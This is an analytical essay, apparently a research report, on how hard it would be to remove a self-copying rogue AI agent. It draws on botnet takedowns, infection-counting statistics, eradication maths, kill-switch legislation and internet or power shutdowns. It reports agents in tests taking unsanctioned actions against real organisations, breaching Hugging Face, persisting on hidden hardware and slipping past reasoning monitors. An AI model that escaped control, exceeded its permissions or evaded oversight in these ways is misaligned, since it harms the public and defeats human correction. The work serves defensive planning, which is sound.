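*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024 by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, describes agents that earn money, for instance through fraud, and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. It thought the authorities would struggle to shut down agents running on many small, hidden groups of processors.

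METR's scenario concerns machines with GPUs and hardly covers routers and cameras, so it provides little evidence about how hard small devices would be to clean. But agents based on GPU machines could keep returning to small devices that defenders had already cleaned.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they had to. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run it afterwards. It would therefore be much easier for governments to monitor training than to locate every small cluster that could run a finished model. Barnett considers the release of an autonomous model almost impossible to reverse, and thinks shutting down a dangerous one "could prove extraordinarily difficult".

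Neither account reports an experiment, and the two are not independent, because Barnett cites METR for the idea that such systems might copy themselves and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued for a halt to frontier AI development, but the point about GPUs doesn't depend on views about AI policy. Barnett also accepts that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being close to capable of large-scale harm. Such an agent might resemble Mozi, which survives on thousands of devices although nobody seems to be running it.

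### What models could do by late 2026

Both accounts assume agents that can work on their own for long periods. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged that sustained autonomous operation was not yet feasible. According to the report, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

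Errors matter because they compound. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct mistakes, it will complete a 32-step task only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 72% of the time. A modest gain in reliability, or in the ability to recover from mistakes, can therefore be enough for an agent that usually fails to start completing most of its tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack against a small, weakly defended company network. The attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

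The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed.

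| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the models tested their own guesses about how to get in, and made new tools or fixed broken ones. No model had done this on the institute's earlier test networks. The February judgement is therefore out of date for work lasting hours or a day or two. The newer models could recover from setbacks, something Bengio and colleagues had identified as a weakness of earlier models.

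The test doesn't show that an agent could survive for months while people tried to remove it. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. A test of removal would need them even more. Zero Energy was also a company network, so the result is only indirect evidence about routers and TV boxes.

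In a separate evaluation, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware and found clearer limits. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real systems by accident during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most used basic means, such as exposed login details. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, a report by the consultancy Booz Allen treats the July breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as the first complete intrusion by a model outside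 a laboratory.

On 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute's *Incident Report* says that the institute had run one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and that in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

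That hour is encouraging, but the agents were running on the institute's own systems, so its staff knew which machines to stop. Defenders would not know this if an agent had moved to other people's computers. No public report of these incidents describes an agent that kept running after its testers had stopped it.

### The case that an agent would be easier to remove

A botnet operator can direct a million cameras from one cheap server, but an AI agent needs a machine that can run its model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, one agent working continuously would cost about $96,000 a year, and a thousand would cost $96 million. An open-weight model might be much cheaper, and an agent on hijacked GPUs would pay nothing. But the owner of those GPUs would pay for the electricity and have less computing power left, and so would have more reason to investigate than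 the owner of an infected camera, who loses almost nothing.

Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is concentrated in relatively few large data centres, whose operators could look for a rogue agent without entering anyone's home. Computing power elsewhere still matters because an agent needs only a small amount of it. Barnett also cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that continues, more ordinary machines may become able to run a capable agent.

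Moving a large model takes time as well. The weights of the biggest open models come to about 1 TB. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would take more than four and a half days to send them, while a 10-gigabit-per-second link in a data centre would take about 13 minutes. A sudden transfer of that size might attract attention, as the data leaving the AI Security Institute did.

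Smaller models avoid both problems but are less capable, and those that fit on a TV box fall far short of the models that succeeded on Zero Energy. OpenAI holds the weights of the successful models, so it can stop them by switching off its own servers.

Copies of an agent could also fail without outside intervention. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents make up answers, lose track of long tasks and are sensitive to small changes in their instructions. Copies that had each altered their own code might no longer work together, or might compete for the same machines, as Mirai's operators did. Copies of the University of Toronto's experimental worm shared work successfully, but only in tests of seven days each, and nobody has published a test lasting months.

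Defenders can use AI too. The AI Security Institute used frontier models to search its own cloud systems for two weeks and found several real faults, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

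This helps mainly with equipment that can receive the fixes. AI could help an engineer write an update for an abandoned router, but it can't supply the maker's signature or get the owner to install the file. Dave Chismon of the NCSC has argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. The difference is especially large on household devices, where a defender needs the owner's consent or a court's permission and a rogue agent would act without either.

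### Malware that changes during a clean-up

Malware code has never been completely static. Sality was an exceptionally easy target because it used a 20-year-old protocol, but Conficker's author released a new version within weeks of the defenders' first success, and Kimwolf's developers added backup channels within about two months of losing their domains. These changes took people weeks, so defenders could usually finish at least one operation before the malware changed.

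With a capable agent, defenders can no longer safely assume that the malware will stay the same during a clean-up. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took less than a day to work its way through an unfamiliar network, making or repairing tools as it went. The FBI's deletion of PlugX took more than four months and depended on one built-in command working the same way throughout. If an agent could revise its implants every few days, defenders running a similar clean-up would keep finding versions on which they had never tested their removal command. However, the institute's models were repairing tools for breaking in, and no public test has measured how well an agent can rewrite its implants while defenders remove them.

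An agent also can't rewrite a program on a device it can't reach. Once defenders have cut off a foothold completely, its code stays the same, and they can study it for as long as they need. The exception is a device that holds a full copy of the agent, because that copy can change its own code without contacting anyone. Since the agent can rewrite the programs it still reaches, the order of the work matters more than it did with most botnets. Closing every known channel at once, as CrowdStrike and its partners did with Glassworm, would leave the agent little chance to respond, while cleaning devices gradually as it continued to reach them would give it months to adapt.

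### Whether defenders can list every way in

Mirai relied on a few dozen factory passwords, and most of its descendants have used flaws that were already public. A defender could list these weaknesses and fix them one by one, at least on devices that accept updates.

Frontier models can now find new ways into a system. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 serious known vulnerabilities, and that the model discovered and used two previously unknown ones during the test. OpenAI has classed the model's hacking ability as "Critical", meaning that under the right conditions it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. The AI Security Institute said that its own results supported this rating. The NCSC responded to those results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

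Nearly all actual attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, often using cheap open models. The agency added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". As recently as September, officials had seen software makers release fixes at a record rate but no matching rise in attacks. Attackers have since begun to catch up by exploiting familiar weaknesses faster.

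The assumption fails for the strongest models but mostly holds for the weaker ones that attackers have been using. The distinction matters less for unpatchable devices, because their known flaws stay open anyway. The many new fixes may even make these devices less secure, since publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to anyone studying devices that will never receive it.

Measures that don't depend on knowing the flaw should hold up better. For example, a firewall that isolates a device blocks traffic from other machines whether or not the attack is known. The firewall then becomes the weak point, and the attacks on Cisco's products show that firewalls can have unknown flaws too.

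### When there is nobody to arrest

Arrests have mattered a great deal in botnet takedowns. The clearest example is Kelihos, a botnet that sent spam and stole passwords. Security companies took it down in 2011, 2012 and 2013, and each time it came back in a new version. In April 2017 Spanish police arrested its Russian operator, Peter Levashov, as the FBI and its partners took over the botnet's peer-to-peer network. Kelihos did not return. Several of these operations used similar technical methods, so the arrest is probably the main reason the last one succeeded.

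| Botnet | What happened to the operator | What happened to the botnet |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, 2011–2013 | Remained free | Returned after each of three takedowns |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Charged but never caught | A successor appeared within weeks but stayed much smaller |
| Mirai, 2016–2018 | Three creators pleaded guilty | Other people kept running copies |
| Kelihos, 2017 | Arrested | No known return |
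| JackSkid, 2026 | No known arrest | The same operator apparently had a new botnet within days |
| Kimwolf, 2026 | A suspect faces charges | Inactive by June; rivals took over the devices |

These are well-known cases and may not be typical. GameOver Zeus shows that a thorough takedown can do lasting damage to a botnet while its operator is still free. Arrests worked best when one person or a small group had the code, the passwords and the knowledge needed to rebuild. They did little against Mirai because its source code was public and anyone could use it to build a new botnet.

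A self-copying agent would be closer to Mirai. If a person had released it, police could arrest that person, but the copies already running would keep running. If it had escaped by accident, its developer might well help the authorities, which no botnet operator does willingly. The developer would know how the model behaves and might recognise its output. But Reid and colleagues note that agents operating across the open internet have no central governing authority, and a developer who has lost control of an agent can't just order it to stop.

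Defenders have assumed that they can arrest a botnet's operator. However capable the model is, this assumption fails more completely than their others because a rogue agent has no human operator. Defenders would instead have to find the machines that run the model. That might be quick if the machines were all in one data centre, as at the AI Security Institute. If the agent had thousands of full copies in different countries, seizing one machine would be more like arresting a single Mirai operator, because the other copies would keep running.

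### Whether an agent would give up

Criminals sometimes abandon a botnet, as Conficker's operators did. But not every botnet operator is motivated by profit. Volt Typhoon, which used its botnet for state hacking, began rebuilding it after the FBI's clean-up.

Most official forecasts about AI and hacking concern human attackers who use AI as a tool. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. A rogue agent might want money only to pay for computing power. It would pursue whatever goals its instructions and training had given it, and making the botnet unprofitable might not stop it. The Toronto worm got into difficult machines largely because its copies kept trying after repeated failures.

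An agent might also stop for reasons that would not apply to a criminal running a botnet. It could lose track of its task, conclude that it had finished, or fill its notes with errors until its copies no longer did anything useful. There is too little evidence to say which is more likely over months or years.

Limited resources would still restrain an agent, but differently. A criminal running a botnet gives up when the income no longer justifies the effort, while an agent has to stop when it has no machine left that can run its model. Defenders could bring that about by finding the machines, but they could not infer it from a lack of attacks, because an agent still running somewhere might do nothing visible from outside.

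## Knowing when the last copy is gone

Defenders usually measure what is left of a botnet by counting internet addresses. These counts can show whether an outbreak is shrinking, but they can't show that it has ended, because a copy that sends no traffic doesn't appear in them. An agent could start again from a single such copy if it is complete.

### How defenders count infections

The table lists the main ways of finding infected devices.

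| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sinkhole | Addresses that contact the defenders' server | Devices that are switched off, code that stays silent, and full copies that need no commands |
| Internet scan | Devices that answer a connection from outside | Most devices behind home routers |
| Darknet or honeypot | Addresses that search for new victims | Malware that has stopped searching |
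| Internet provider's records | The customer behind an address | Infections that nobody has reported, and which device in the home is infected |
| Inspection | What is stored on one device | All the devices nobody inspects, and implants deeper than the inspection goes |

All of these methods except inspection rely on addresses, which don't match devices one to one. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of a Dutch service that passes infection reports to providers, describes two ways this can distort counts. The devices in a home normally share one public address, so several infected devices can count as one. Many providers also change their customers' addresses, so one device can count as several.

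Sharing is common on larger networks too. *Monitoring Security of Enterprise Hosts via DNS Data Analysis* (2022) identified 2,488 apparently infected machines on a university campus, but 302 of them were Wi-Fi gateways, each with several devices behind it.

The longer the counting period, the more changing IP addresses distort the count. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues) cites an earlier finding that even daily counts overstated the size of Torpig, a botnet that stole banking details, by 36.5%. Researchers therefore often count only the addresses active within 15 to 60 minutes. That avoids most double counting but leaves out every device switched off at the time. Since people in different countries use their devices at different hours, a count taken in any single hour misses part of the botnet.

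Böck and colleagues instead correct for how long customers keep an address. In its simplest form, their method is:

devices ≈ addresses × *d* ÷ (*d* + *T*)

Here *d* is how long a customer keeps an address and *T* is how long the observation lasts. If defenders see 8,000 addresses in a week at a provider that changes them daily, they are probably dealing with about 1,000 devices (8,000 × 1 ÷ 8). Each device appears under eight addresses on average, instead of seven, because the week usually begins partway through the 24 hours that a device keeps an address.

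Real providers are less regular in how long an address lasts. Two-thirds of Deutsche Telekom's addresses lasted 24 hours, while Bell Canada's followed no clear pattern. The researchers therefore average the formula over each provider's own data. They estimate that over 28 days their method was 69% more accurate for Mirai than the best earlier one. The method still can't count devices whose addresses nobody has observed.

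A stable total can also be misleading. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) tracked Mozi and another peer-to-peer botnet, Hajime, and found that about as many infections appeared each day as disappeared. People might have been cleaning devices as fast as the malware infected others, or the same infected devices might have been restarting. More than half of the infected devices stayed the same from day to day, so people were probably cleaning fewer devices than the daily figures suggested.

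A long decline is easier to interpret. *Hunting in the Dark* (2025) followed Crackonosh, which mines cryptocurrency on Windows PCs, and counted the infected addresses that were always on. They fell from about 6,000 in 2022 to 3,000 in 2024 and 1,600 in 2025. The count leaves out PCs that people switch off at night, but this matters less for a trend than for a total. If the decline continued at the same average rate, the count would take about 17 more years to fall to a single address.

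### Sality's three figures

Figures for a single botnet can differ widely, as they do for Sality, the botnet of Windows PCs whose peer lists defenders replaced in August 2026. Europol linked more than 11 million addresses to it over its lifetime and put its peak at up to one million infected machines, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). CrowdStrike counted just over 15,000 machines at the time of the disruption.

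CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* warns that the two larger figures describe historical reach, but CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* treated each address as a device and reported that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices. Ten thousand PCs that each got a new address every day could account for 11 million addresses in about three of the 23 years Sality was active.

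The lowest figure was probably too low. By 4 September, CrowdStrike was reporting more than 33,000 infected machines, according to Smith's *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup*. CrowdStrike could see most infected PCs only when they contacted a sinkhole, and more of them presumably did so over time. It may also have counted some PCs twice under different addresses. If 33,000 is right, a defender who stopped after cleaning 15,000 PCs would have left more than half of them infected.

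Counts over a short, stated period are more useful than lifetime totals. ITPro's *Task force silences massive Andromeda botnet* reports that in 2017 Microsoft logged around two million addresses infected with the Andromeda malware in 48 hours. By Böck and colleagues' formula, that would mean about 670,000 devices if every address changed daily, and more if addresses lasted longer.

### What a clean sample can show

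Defenders who can't check every device could test a random sample. Suppose they have cleaned up an outbreak on three million devices, about the combined size of the four botnets in the March 2026 takedown. They test 10,000 of these devices and find no infection.

If a share *p* of the devices is infected, the chance that *n* random tests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug researchers use it to estimate the maximum rate of a side effect they haven't seen. With 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.03%, or about 900 of the three million devices. If the test detects only half of the infected devices, the limit doubles to about 1,800.

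Reducing an ordinary botnet from three million devices to 900 would be an extraordinary success. But a rogue agent reduced to 900 devices could start spreading again if even one of them held a full copy of it.

If one infected device remains among *N*, a perfect test of *n* random devices will miss it with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. When defenders test 10,000 devices out of three million, that probability is 99.7%. The table shows how many devices they would have to test to have a 95% chance of finding at least one infection.

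| Infected devices left among 3 million | Tests needed if the test is perfect | Tests needed if it detects half |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | About 10,000 | About 20,000 |
| 100 | About 89,000 | About 177,000 |
| 10 | About 777,000 | About 1.55 million |
| 1 | 2.85 million | Not achievable, even by testing all 3 million once |

Repeating an imperfect test helps if it misses infections at random. Five rounds of a test that detects half of infected devices would find a given infection 97% of the time. But if an implant hides from the test, every round will miss it.

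The arithmetic also works only for a random sample, which requires a list of devices to choose from and owners who agree to a test. Volunteers tend to be unusual, as the Yokohama website's users were. The US Department of Justice noted that two of the March botnets targeted devices that are normally behind a firewall, where an outside scan can't reach them.

Vets face a similar problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of a disease. Absolute proof would require a perfect test of every animal, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) point out in a review, so vets instead choose a low level of infection, called the design prevalence, and show that their testing would probably have detected the disease at that level. This is reasonable for a contagious disease, which would normally have spread at least that far if it were present, but a dormant copy of an agent may not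 have spread at all.

Meletis and colleagues also recommend concentrating tests where infection is most likely. For an agent, that means the machines that could run its model. If only 20,000 of the three million devices had enough memory, defenders could have a 95% chance of finding the last working full copy by testing 19,000 of those 20,000. They would need to define clearly what they were looking for, since an open-weight model on someone's gaming PC may have nothing to do with the agent.

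### Combining the search with what came before

A clean search means more if the clean-up before it was thorough. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, give the example of two islands where people put out poison for rats, covering one island completely and leaving large gaps on the other. If equally careful searches then find no rats on either island, there is still more reason to believe that the first is free of them. The calculation uses Bayes' theorem:

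probability that it is gone = *prior* ÷ [*prior* + (1 − *prior*) × (1 − *S*)]

The *prior* is how likely eradication seemed before the search, and *S* is the chance that the search would find a surviving copy if there were one. If the prior is 50% and *S* is 90%, finding no copies raises the probability of eradication to 91%. A prior of 80% and an *S* of 60% also give 91%.

If one infected device remains among three million, a perfect test of 10,000 devices has only a 0.33% chance (*S*) of finding it. A clean result would show that infections were rare, but it would raise the defenders' confidence that the agent was gone only from 50% to 50.1%.

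Dividing the work by region also raises the chance of a false declaration somewhere. Ramsey and colleagues calculate that if managers declare ten zones clear at 95% confidence each, there is a 40% chance that at least one declaration is wrong. If 100 countries each declared themselves free of an agent, each declaration would need 99.95% confidence to give 95% confidence that all were correct, assuming that their errors were independent.

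### Making devices prove what they run

Testing millions of devices would be more practical if each could give trustworthy evidence about its own software. Firmware attestation, a form of remote attestation, is meant to provide this:

1. A trusted computer, the verifier, sends the device a new random number.
2. Protected code on the device combines this number with the contents of its program memory to calculate a check value, and authenticates the result with a secret key.
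3. The verifier compares the result with what the correct firmware would produce.

The random number prevents an infected device from resending an old, clean report. The key has to be out of reach of all other software, or malware could use it to forge a report.

Small memory doesn't rule out attestation. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) covers devices with no more than 64 KB, far less than a cheap camera has. The larger obstacle is that the protection attestation relies on, like secure boot, usually has to be built in at the factory. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) lists the usual foundations for this protection as memory that can't be changed, secret keys in protected hardware, and separate security chips. If an attacker compromises that foundation, nothing that depends on it can be trusted. Most household devices lack a suitable foundation or have no attestation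 software that uses it.

The verifier also needs to know the correct firmware for every model and version. If a TV box was infected before sale, the maker's official firmware may already contain the malware, so the box would pass. The check also covers only program memory at one moment, so it would miss malware stored among the owner's settings.

### Dormant copies

Gruetzemacher worries that dormant copies on consumer devices could become active again once governments lifted restrictions, and concludes that responders must neutralise an agent before relaxing containment. This is sound advice, but the framework leaves verification outside its scope, so it doesn't explain how responders would know they had succeeded.

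Waiting for survivors to show up works better against animals than it would against dormant software. Surviving pests breed, so Ramsey and colleagues assume in their models that pests become easier to detect over time, and managers keep up cheap monitoring in areas they have already declared clear. A dormant copy of an agent can go years without replicating, so waiting may not make it easier to detect.

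No public test has shown an agent returning in this way, and the small memories and slow connections of household devices would make it difficult. A copy that became active would also have to run somewhere and communicate, which would give defenders another chance to find it. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until verification is complete.

The surest alternatives are to leave restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher expects governments to reject these measures unless the damage was close to existential.

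### Who would declare the end

Nobody has the job of declaring a botnet gone. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Sality had been disrupted and that work to find and clean infected machines was continuing. CyberScoop called the botnet dismantled and reported CrowdStrike's view that the operator couldn't recover it, although The Record was less certain.

Someone would have to decide more clearly that a rogue agent was gone, because governments might be keeping equipment offline until then. National cybersecurity agencies could assess their own countries' networks. The developer would know the most about the model, but would also have a strong interest in announcing that the danger was over. The World Health Organization had an independent commission review the evidence before declaring smallpox eradicated in 1980, but no comparable body exists for AI.

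Meletis and colleagues describe how countries that use different methods can be compared if they agree on the confidence they must reach instead of the tests they must carry out. Governments could agree on such a standard before an incident so that they don't have to choose one while under pressure to reopen.

Stopping too early can leave defenders facing a stronger opponent. The Kelihos botnet came back more robust after each takedown, according to CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER*. Kelihos had first appeared three months after researchers neutralised its predecessor, Waledac, in September 2010. Stopping too late also does harm, since homes would stay in quarantine and hospitals would keep working without some of their equipment.

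Pest managers often use a simple rule to declare a pest eradicated, such as two years without a sighting. *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant* instead looks for the stopping time with the lowest total cost, which is the cost of monitoring so far plus the chance that ants remain multiplied by the cost of wrongly declaring eradication. Its figures come from a Japanese programme that spent about 40,000 yen a month on monitoring each site.

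Applied to an agent, the rule depends heavily on how bad a return would be. Suppose restrictions cost $1 billion a month and a return would cost $100 billion. Another month of restrictions is worthwhile only if it takes more than one percentage point off the chance that the agent has survived. If a return would cost $10 trillion, a reduction of a hundredth of a point is enough. Ramsey and colleagues acknowledge that even for animals, managers often can't put a figure on the cost of a false declaration, and estimates for an AI agent would be far less certain.

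New Zealand accepts a known risk of error when it declares areas free of cattle tuberculosis in wild possums. According to *Roll-Back Eradication of Bovine Tuberculosis (TB) From Wildlife in New Zealand*, managers and their partners subjectively chose a 95% threshold for these declarations and expect the disease to re-emerge in up to 5% of the areas. The risk is tolerable because they can treat an area again. Governments could take a similar approach to an agent if its return would be small and easy to notice. They could reopen one region at a time and end the most expensive restrictions first, while leaving sinkholes and traffic filters in place for years.

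## Emergency shutdowns of networks and power, and AI sent against AI

If an agent kept returning after every takedown and clean-up, governments might consider shutting down the networks or power it depended on, or releasing other software to hunt it. No government is publicly known to have tried either against a rogue AI agent, so the evidence comes from a few planning papers and exercises, and from worms whose creators said they wanted to protect the devices they infected.

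### Matching the response to the danger

Gruetzemacher divides emergency measures into three classes, according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | How far the disruption goes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Parts of the critical infrastructure, mainly computing and networks | Shutting down cloud regions; dividing or cutting networks |
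| 2 | Critical infrastructure over wide areas | Shutting down power and industrial production |

Under this framework, governments should use a class of measures once the incident is about as damaging as the measures would be. Class 2 could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher suggests reserving it for cases where humanity is about to lose power over its own future. The rule is hard to apply to an agent that spreads quietly. Officials would have to act on a forecast of the damage, because if they counted only the damage already done, they would leave the agent alone while it was still easy to contain.

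Gruetzemacher also distinguishes automatic circuit-breakers from deliberate escalation. Circuit-breakers suit accidents, such as AI systems that react to each other faster than people can follow. Like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge, they trip at a preset threshold, and operators can reset them quickly. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

Escalation is for an agent that resists removal. Officials choose each step, harsher steps need higher-level approval, and each step stays in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone. An agent that escaped by accident could still require escalation if it then resisted. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm could itself cause a disaster.

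Household devices are a weak point in the scheme. Class 1 assumes that the agent depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach and control, but Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated agent may have spread to consumer systems that are harder to target. One scenario in the framework is a swarm of fairly simple agents that copy themselves across cloud servers, home devices and network equipment, which makes the swarm difficult to eradicate. Although a government can order a data centre to switch off a group of GPUs, it can't realistically make ten million households unplug a TV box. It would be left with shutting off the internet connections and power supplies that those households share with everyone else.

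### Switching off the model at its developer

The least damaging measure is for the company running the model to stop it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI monitor now checks agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company wants shutdowns to become fully automatic in severe cases.

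A shutdown switch only helps if someone notices that it is needed. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. According to Axios, the monitoring detected 8 of the attacks every time and 20 never, leaving 12 that it detected only sometimes. METR spent three weeks attacking the same system and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

Governments can already force a company to withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export control directive to take Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, criticized the directive as a "blunt trade instrument" with no defined thresholds or intermediate steps.

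Lieu's alternative is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off particular users and shut the model down. If the Department of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, it could order a company to act. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which might help defenders recognise copies elsewhere.

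The bill covers models that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop at US cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department would revise these definitions every year.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which came days before the bill, began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the law might not have applied to it. The bill describes red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. Lawyers could therefore argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet, though the model would still have been unreleased.

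In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted Congress to pass it before its current term ended.

All these switches work through something the company controls, such as its servers or its customers' accounts. They could stop an agent whose footholds on routers send requests to a hosted model. They wouldn't affect a full copy on somebody else's GPU, because the company has no connection to that machine, and an order under the bill to stop the model wouldn't create one. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu based the case for urgency on closed-weight models, whose weights normally stay with the developer. The bill suits those much better than open-weight models.

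A switch built into the hardware could reach further. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, which in principle would let the authorities disable GPUs that an agent had hijacked. But the chips would have to resist determined attempts to bypass the licence, and the countries with access to them would have to agree to require it. The proposal concerns advanced AI chips, so it would not cover the processors in phones and TV boxes. It would also leave out GPUs sold earlier without the mechanism.

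### Shutting down the internet

Switching off one company's servers might not stop an agent that had already spread worldwide. Vermeer (2025) examines more extreme measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. The paper considers only options that could have a global effect and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

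The agent in Vermeer's paper threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. It is far more dangerous than one that merely persists on cameras, so it would justify far more damaging countermeasures. Even so, most of the paper's conclusions are discouraging.

One way to shut down the internet would be to stop its networks from announcing to each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control most of these carriers at the same time, and many are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable agent might also find routes through smaller networks.

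Vermeer thinks the domain name system might be easier to stop. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of it. Nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Other computers keep copies of the records, so names would keep working for a while after a shutdown, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. The internet would then be almost unusable for people, but an agent could store numerical addresses and use those instead, as the spying program PlugX did to contact its server.

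Disconnecting cables would be harder to get around, but also much harder to carry out. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and over 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could still travel over private cables, domestic connections and satellites. Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible within any useful time.

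The collateral damage would be severe, because financial systems, public safety services, traffic control and industrial plants all use the internet. Vermeer concludes that attacks on routing or domain names might work, at least temporarily, if the agent couldn't find a way around them. But none of the three methods would eradicate it.

A network shutdown, like the seizure of a command server, would leave footholds in place and full copies running. A model split across several TV boxes in one home could also keep running, because the boxes can communicate through the local router without an internet connection.

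A shutdown would also disable most of the defenders' methods. Sinkholes, remote deletion and firmware downloads all need a network, and Vermeer notes that people would have to coordinate the eradication without the internet. A partial shutdown might therefore be more useful than a complete one. Internet providers could block ordinary traffic but allow a short list of addresses for updates and clean-up tools, much as the European provider in Çetin's study did for infected customers. Nobody has tried this with a whole country, and the agent might find a way to use the permitted addresses.

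### Cutting the power

A blackout would restart every device that has no battery or other backup, which would clear Mirai but not malware in permanent storage. Data centres usually have generators, and phones and laptops have batteries, so the machines best able to run a model would be among the last to stop.

The cleared devices could still be reinfected, which took less than two minutes on average for the router in the Delft test. A national blackout might therefore do little more than restart the devices, at great expense, unless the network stayed down while people secured them.

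Switching off a particular data centre or region makes more sense if defenders know where the agent's model is running. Vermeer prefers such measures to the most extreme option in the RAND paper, which is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys or disables the electronics the agent needs.

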